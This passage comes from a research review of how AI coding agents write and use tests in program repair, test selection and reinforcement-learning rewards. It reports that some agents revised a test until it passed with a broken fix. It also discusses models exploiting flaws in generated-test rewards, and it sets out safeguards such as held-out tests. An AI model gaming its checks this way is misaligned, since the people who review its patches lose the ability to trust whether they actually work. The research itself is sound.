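| Kimi K2 Thinking | 97.6% | 63.4% |
| MiniMax M2 | 98.6% | 61.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | 88.4% | 60.0% |

GPT-5.2 almost never wrote a test file but came close to the best score. This is weak evidence about the value of tests, because the models also differ in ability.

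Many of the test files would make poor filters. On solved issues with test files, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an average of about 5 assertions and 20 print statements. An assertion fails automatically if a value is wrong, but someone has to read a printed value and judge it. The agents apparently used the files mainly to see what the program was doing. More than half of the assertions also required an exact value, which can make a test too strict.

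### Asking for more tests, or fewer

Chen and colleagues then asked two of the models to write at least one new test file per issue, and told two others to write none:

| Model | New instruction | Solved before (of 500) | Solved after | Change in input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write tests | 359 | 359 | +9.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write tests | 371 | 366 | −3.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Write no tests | 317 | 304 | −49.0% |
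| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Write no tests | 300 | 291 | −32.9% |

None of the differences in the number of solved issues is statistically significant. GPT-5.2 wrote test files for 466 issues where it had written none before, and still solved 359. It solved 27 new issues and no longer solved 27 others. Some of this change is probably random variation, because each model ran only once with each prompt.

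The evidence that the other two models could do without test files is weaker. For Kimi K2 Thinking, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 6.4 percentage points to a gain of 1.2. DeepSeek stopped writing test files on 373 issues. Among those, it solved 28 that it had previously failed, but no longer solved 49 others. Part of that loss may be a selection effect, because DeepSeek's original runs with a test file had succeeded more often than those without one, perhaps because some runs went wrong before DeepSeek could write one. Even if the losses are real, halving the token use would free roughly enough tokens for a second attempt at each issue, which could more than make up for the losses if the system can choose well between the two attempts.

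Agents that wrote no test files could still run the project's existing tests or check behaviour with a short command, so the experiment doesn't compare testing with no testing. The experiment also didn't include an independent filter, and a test that didn't improve the patch it came with might still expose a mistake in another patch.

### Reproducing the bug and running old tests

Agents don't always reproduce the bug, even when they try. Ceka, Mitchell and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Automated Program Repair Agents through the Lens of Traceability*, followed the steps of five repair systems built on GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both now old models. The three systems with a largely fixed workflow (Agentless, AutoCodeRover and MASAI) wrote a reproduction script for every issue. SWE-agent and OpenHands, which choose their own steps, mostly did so for fewer than 80% of issues. The researchers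 examined Agentless and SWE-agent more closely and found that their scripts triggered the bug in only 41% to 57% of cases.

The systems also differed in which regression tests they ran. Ceka and colleagues checked whether each system ran any of the test files that contain the benchmark's pass-to-pass tests. AutoCodeRover always did, because it ran the whole suite. Agentless ran at least one of these files in 45% of cases, and MASAI in only 4%. If an agent runs only irrelevant tests, they may all pass even though its patch breaks something else, so a selection tool such as TestPrune could help.

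SWE-agent produced patches that passed its own script but failed the benchmark's tests on roughly 17% to 30% of the tasks for which it produced a patch, compared with 4% to 5% for Agentless. Ceka and colleagues attribute the difference to Agentless's structured validation. That may be right, but fewer of Agentless's patches passed the script, which also lowers its figure.

One clear advantage of writing the test inside the repair run is that the agent may already know where the bug is. To measure how much this helps, researchers generated 30 scripts for each of 50 issues, both with and without the names of the relevant files and functions. Including the names raised the number of scripts that reproduced the bug from 614 to 697 out of 1,500. For one SymPy issue the number rose from 1 to all 30, but for one Django issue it fell from 17 to 9.

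### Writing the fix and the test together at Google

Google's developers wanted a reproduction test in each AI-written patch because it gave them more confidence in the fix. In *Dynamic Cogeneration of Bug Reproduction Test in Agentic Program Repair*, Cheng, Tufano and colleagues (2026) therefore had the company's repair agent, Passerine, write the fix and the test in the same attempt. They tried this on 120 bugs in six programming languages, with 20 attempts per bug. One version of the agent had to write the test first, another the fix first, and a third could choose the order.

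All three versions correctly fixed about as many bugs as an agent that wrote only fixes, and wrote valid tests for about as many as an agent that wrote only tests. The version that could choose the order did best. It edited a test file first in only about a quarter of the attempts in which it edited anything.

In this experiment, a fix counts as correct if it passes the developers' hidden test, which is a generous standard. In *Evaluating Agent-based Program Repair at Google*, Rondon, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested an earlier version of Passerine on 78 bugs reported by people. It produced a patch that passed the tests for 25.6% of the bugs, but one equivalent to the developers' fix for only 17.9%.

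Cheng and colleagues measured how much the agent's own test reveals about its fix. These are the results for the version that could choose the order:

| Patches considered | Share with a correct fix |
|---|---|
| All | 18% |
| Those without a test | 14% |
| Those with any test | 24% |
| Those whose test fails on the old code and passes with the agent's fix | 44% |
| Those whose test fails on the old code and passes with the developers' fix | 77% |

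Only the first four rows can be used on a new bug, because the last requires the developers' fix. A test that goes from fail to pass on the agent's own patch more than doubles the chance that the fix is correct, but more than half of such fixes are still wrong. About 41% of the correct fixes came with such a test. The precision formula gives about 11% for the wrong ones.

### Why voting penalised patches with tests

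Passerine's original selection rule penalised patches that included a test. It grouped patches by their full text and chose from the largest group, as in majority voting. Suppose five attempts at the username bug contain the same correct fix with five differently worded tests, and two others contain the same wrong fix and no test. The wrong fix gets two votes, and each correct patch gets one. The rule broke ties by choosing the shorter patch, which also put patches with tests at a disadvantage.

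The researchers' preferred replacement groups patches by the fix alone. Within the winning group, it chooses a patch with a test if there is one. They also tried rejecting every patch without a test:

| Selection rule | Precision, correct fix | Recall, correct fix | Precision, correct fix and valid test | Recall, correct fix and valid test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group by full text | 0.30 | 0.81 | 0.08 | 0.57 |
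| Group by fix, prefer tests | 0.31 | 0.76 | 0.16 | 0.71 |
| Reject patches without tests | 0.32 | 0.54 | 0.24 | 0.71 |

Recall here is the share of bugs for which the rule selected a suitable patch, counting only bugs that had one. The preferred rule doubled the share of selected patches with both a correct fix and a valid test, but selected slightly fewer correct fixes. Requiring a test lost many more correct fixes.

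Cheng and colleagues also read 63 failed attempts. The most common problem was a patch with no test, usually because the agent had written one, treated it as temporary and deleted it. Better instructions could probably fix that. More seriously, some agents revised a test until it passed with a broken fix, and some abandoned a correct fix because an unrelated or flaky test had failed.

### Revising patches and tests in a loop

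Letting the model change its test is risky, but the model can then correct a test that reports the bug even when the code is fixed. *CodeMonkeys* (Ehrlich, Brown and colleagues, 2025) describes a repair system with two loops. In the first, Claude 3.5 Sonnet revises a test script until it reports the bug on the old code. In the second, the model writes a fix, runs the script on the code with and without the fix, and revises the fix or the script. The researchers call this "two-sided debugging".

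Each loop runs for at most eight rounds, but the model can end it sooner by approving its own work. If it approves a bad patch, raising the limit doesn't help, but a new run may still find the right fix. CodeMonkeys therefore runs both loops ten times per issue, producing ten patches and ten tests.

To choose a patch, CodeMonkeys runs every test on every patch and keeps the three patches that pass the most. Nine of the ten tests run on each patch come from other runs, so the model did not adjust them to that patch. A model then compares the three finalists, and can write and run new tests to tell them apart. The selected patches solved 57.4% of SWE-bench Verified issues, compared with 45.8% for random selection and 69.8% for perfect selection. Selection accounted for only about 6% of the roughly $2,300 total cost.

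*S\** (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025) separates revision from selection more strictly. It solves programming-competition problems, which come with a few public tests. The model revises each program against these tests for up to two rounds. Adding generated tests to this step didn't consistently help. By the end of revision, most surviving programs pass the public tests, so those tests are little help in choosing between them.

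For each pair of programs that behave differently, the system therefore has a model write new inputs meant to make their outputs differ. It runs both programs on these inputs, and the model judges which output is better. For the username bug, one such input could be a name with a Unicode letter and a trailing newline, which the half-finished patch would accept and the full fix would reject. The model avoids a common source of faulty tests because it doesn't have to predict the right output in advance, but it can still misjudge the outputs it sees.

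Across four models, this method solved an average of 57.5% of problems, compared with 53.8% for a random choice among programs that passed the public tests and 55.3% for selection by generated tests. (The paper prints 53.1% for selection by generated tests, but this doesn't match its own results for the four models.) A more recent system, presented in *Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), needs no model for selection. It uses a fuzzer to generate the inputs and then compares how the programs behave.

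### Generated tests as a training reward

Developers can also use generated tests to train models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training makes the attempts that earned a high reward more likely. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) used this in *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* to train one model to write both programs and tests. Their method, CURE, has the model write 16 programs and 16 tests for each problem and runs every program on every test.

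CURE rewards programs for passing trusted tests that come with the problem, not for passing the model's own. The reward for a generated test depends on how well it separates right programs from wrong ones:

- If every correct program passes the test, the reward is the number of wrong programs that fail it.
- If any correct program fails the test, the penalty is the number of wrong programs that pass it.

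A simpler reward, based only on whether a test accepts every correct program, would encourage tests that accept almost any program. For the username bug, a test that only checks that `"ada"` is a valid name would earn the full reward.

The reward comes from a calculation of when counting passed tests works. Let *u* be the share of generated tests that are right, *r* the chance that a wrong program passes a right test, and *w* the chance that it passes a wrong test. Assume that a correct program passes every right test and fails every wrong one. Its average lead over a wrong program, per test, is then

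*μ* = *u*(1 − *r*) − (1 − *u*)*w*

If *μ* is positive and the tests are independent, a correct program will almost certainly pass more tests than an incorrect one once there are enough tests. In one experiment, CURE reduced *r* to 36.5% and *w* to 9.1%, compared with 42.2% and 14.7% for the simpler reward. With CURE's values, *μ* is positive if at least 13% of the tests are correct. But tests written by the same model often share a misreading of the task, so real tests are less reliable than this suggests.

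On five sets of short programming problems, CURE raised test accuracy by an average of 37.8 percentage points and single-program accuracy by 5.3 points. Accuracy rose by 9.0 points when test results were used to choose the best of 16 programs.

In a separate experiment, Wang and colleagues did reward a model for passing generated tests. A small model trained with CURE wrote the tests, and a larger model was trained using only those tests for its reward. The larger model improved about as much as it did with trusted tests. But it couldn't edit the tests, and training lasted only 150 steps. Longer training would give it more chance to learn mistakes that the tests don't catch.

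*RM -RF* (2026) describes a related method, UTRL, which trains one model to write tests that catch a second model's bugs and trains the second to pass those tests. A small Qwen model trained this way wrote better tests than GPT-4.1. Such training needs some protection against unfair tests, since even correct programs would fail a test that requires an invented error message.

### Keeping a test useful as a check

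Revising a patch against a test makes the test less informative, even if the agent never changes the test. Ahmed and colleagues showed this directly when they found that most patches that passed only after revision were wrong. If an agent always continued until its test passed, wrong patches would pass as often as correct ones, and the result couldn't be used to tell them apart. In practice, agents often give up or submit without a working test, which is why the agent's own test was still useful in the Google experiment.

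The obvious safeguard is to judge the final patch with tests that the agent hasn't seen. BRT Agent's tests met this condition in Google's earlier experiment, because Passerine had written its patches without them. Hiding a test's code isn't enough if the system still uses the result to revise the patch, since the agent can keep changing the patch until the test passes. This may be why Ahmed and colleagues saw no clear benefit when they told Claude only whether its patch had passed.

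A system can restore the project's original test files before the final check, so an agent can't pass by weakening them. It should also run the agent's new test on the unpatched code, as Google's system does, to reject tests that pass even without the patch.

Holding tests back prevents the agent from using them to find its mistakes. A system with ten generated tests might show the agent five and keep five for the final check. The final check would expose a patch fitted too closely to the first five, but not a misreading that all ten share.
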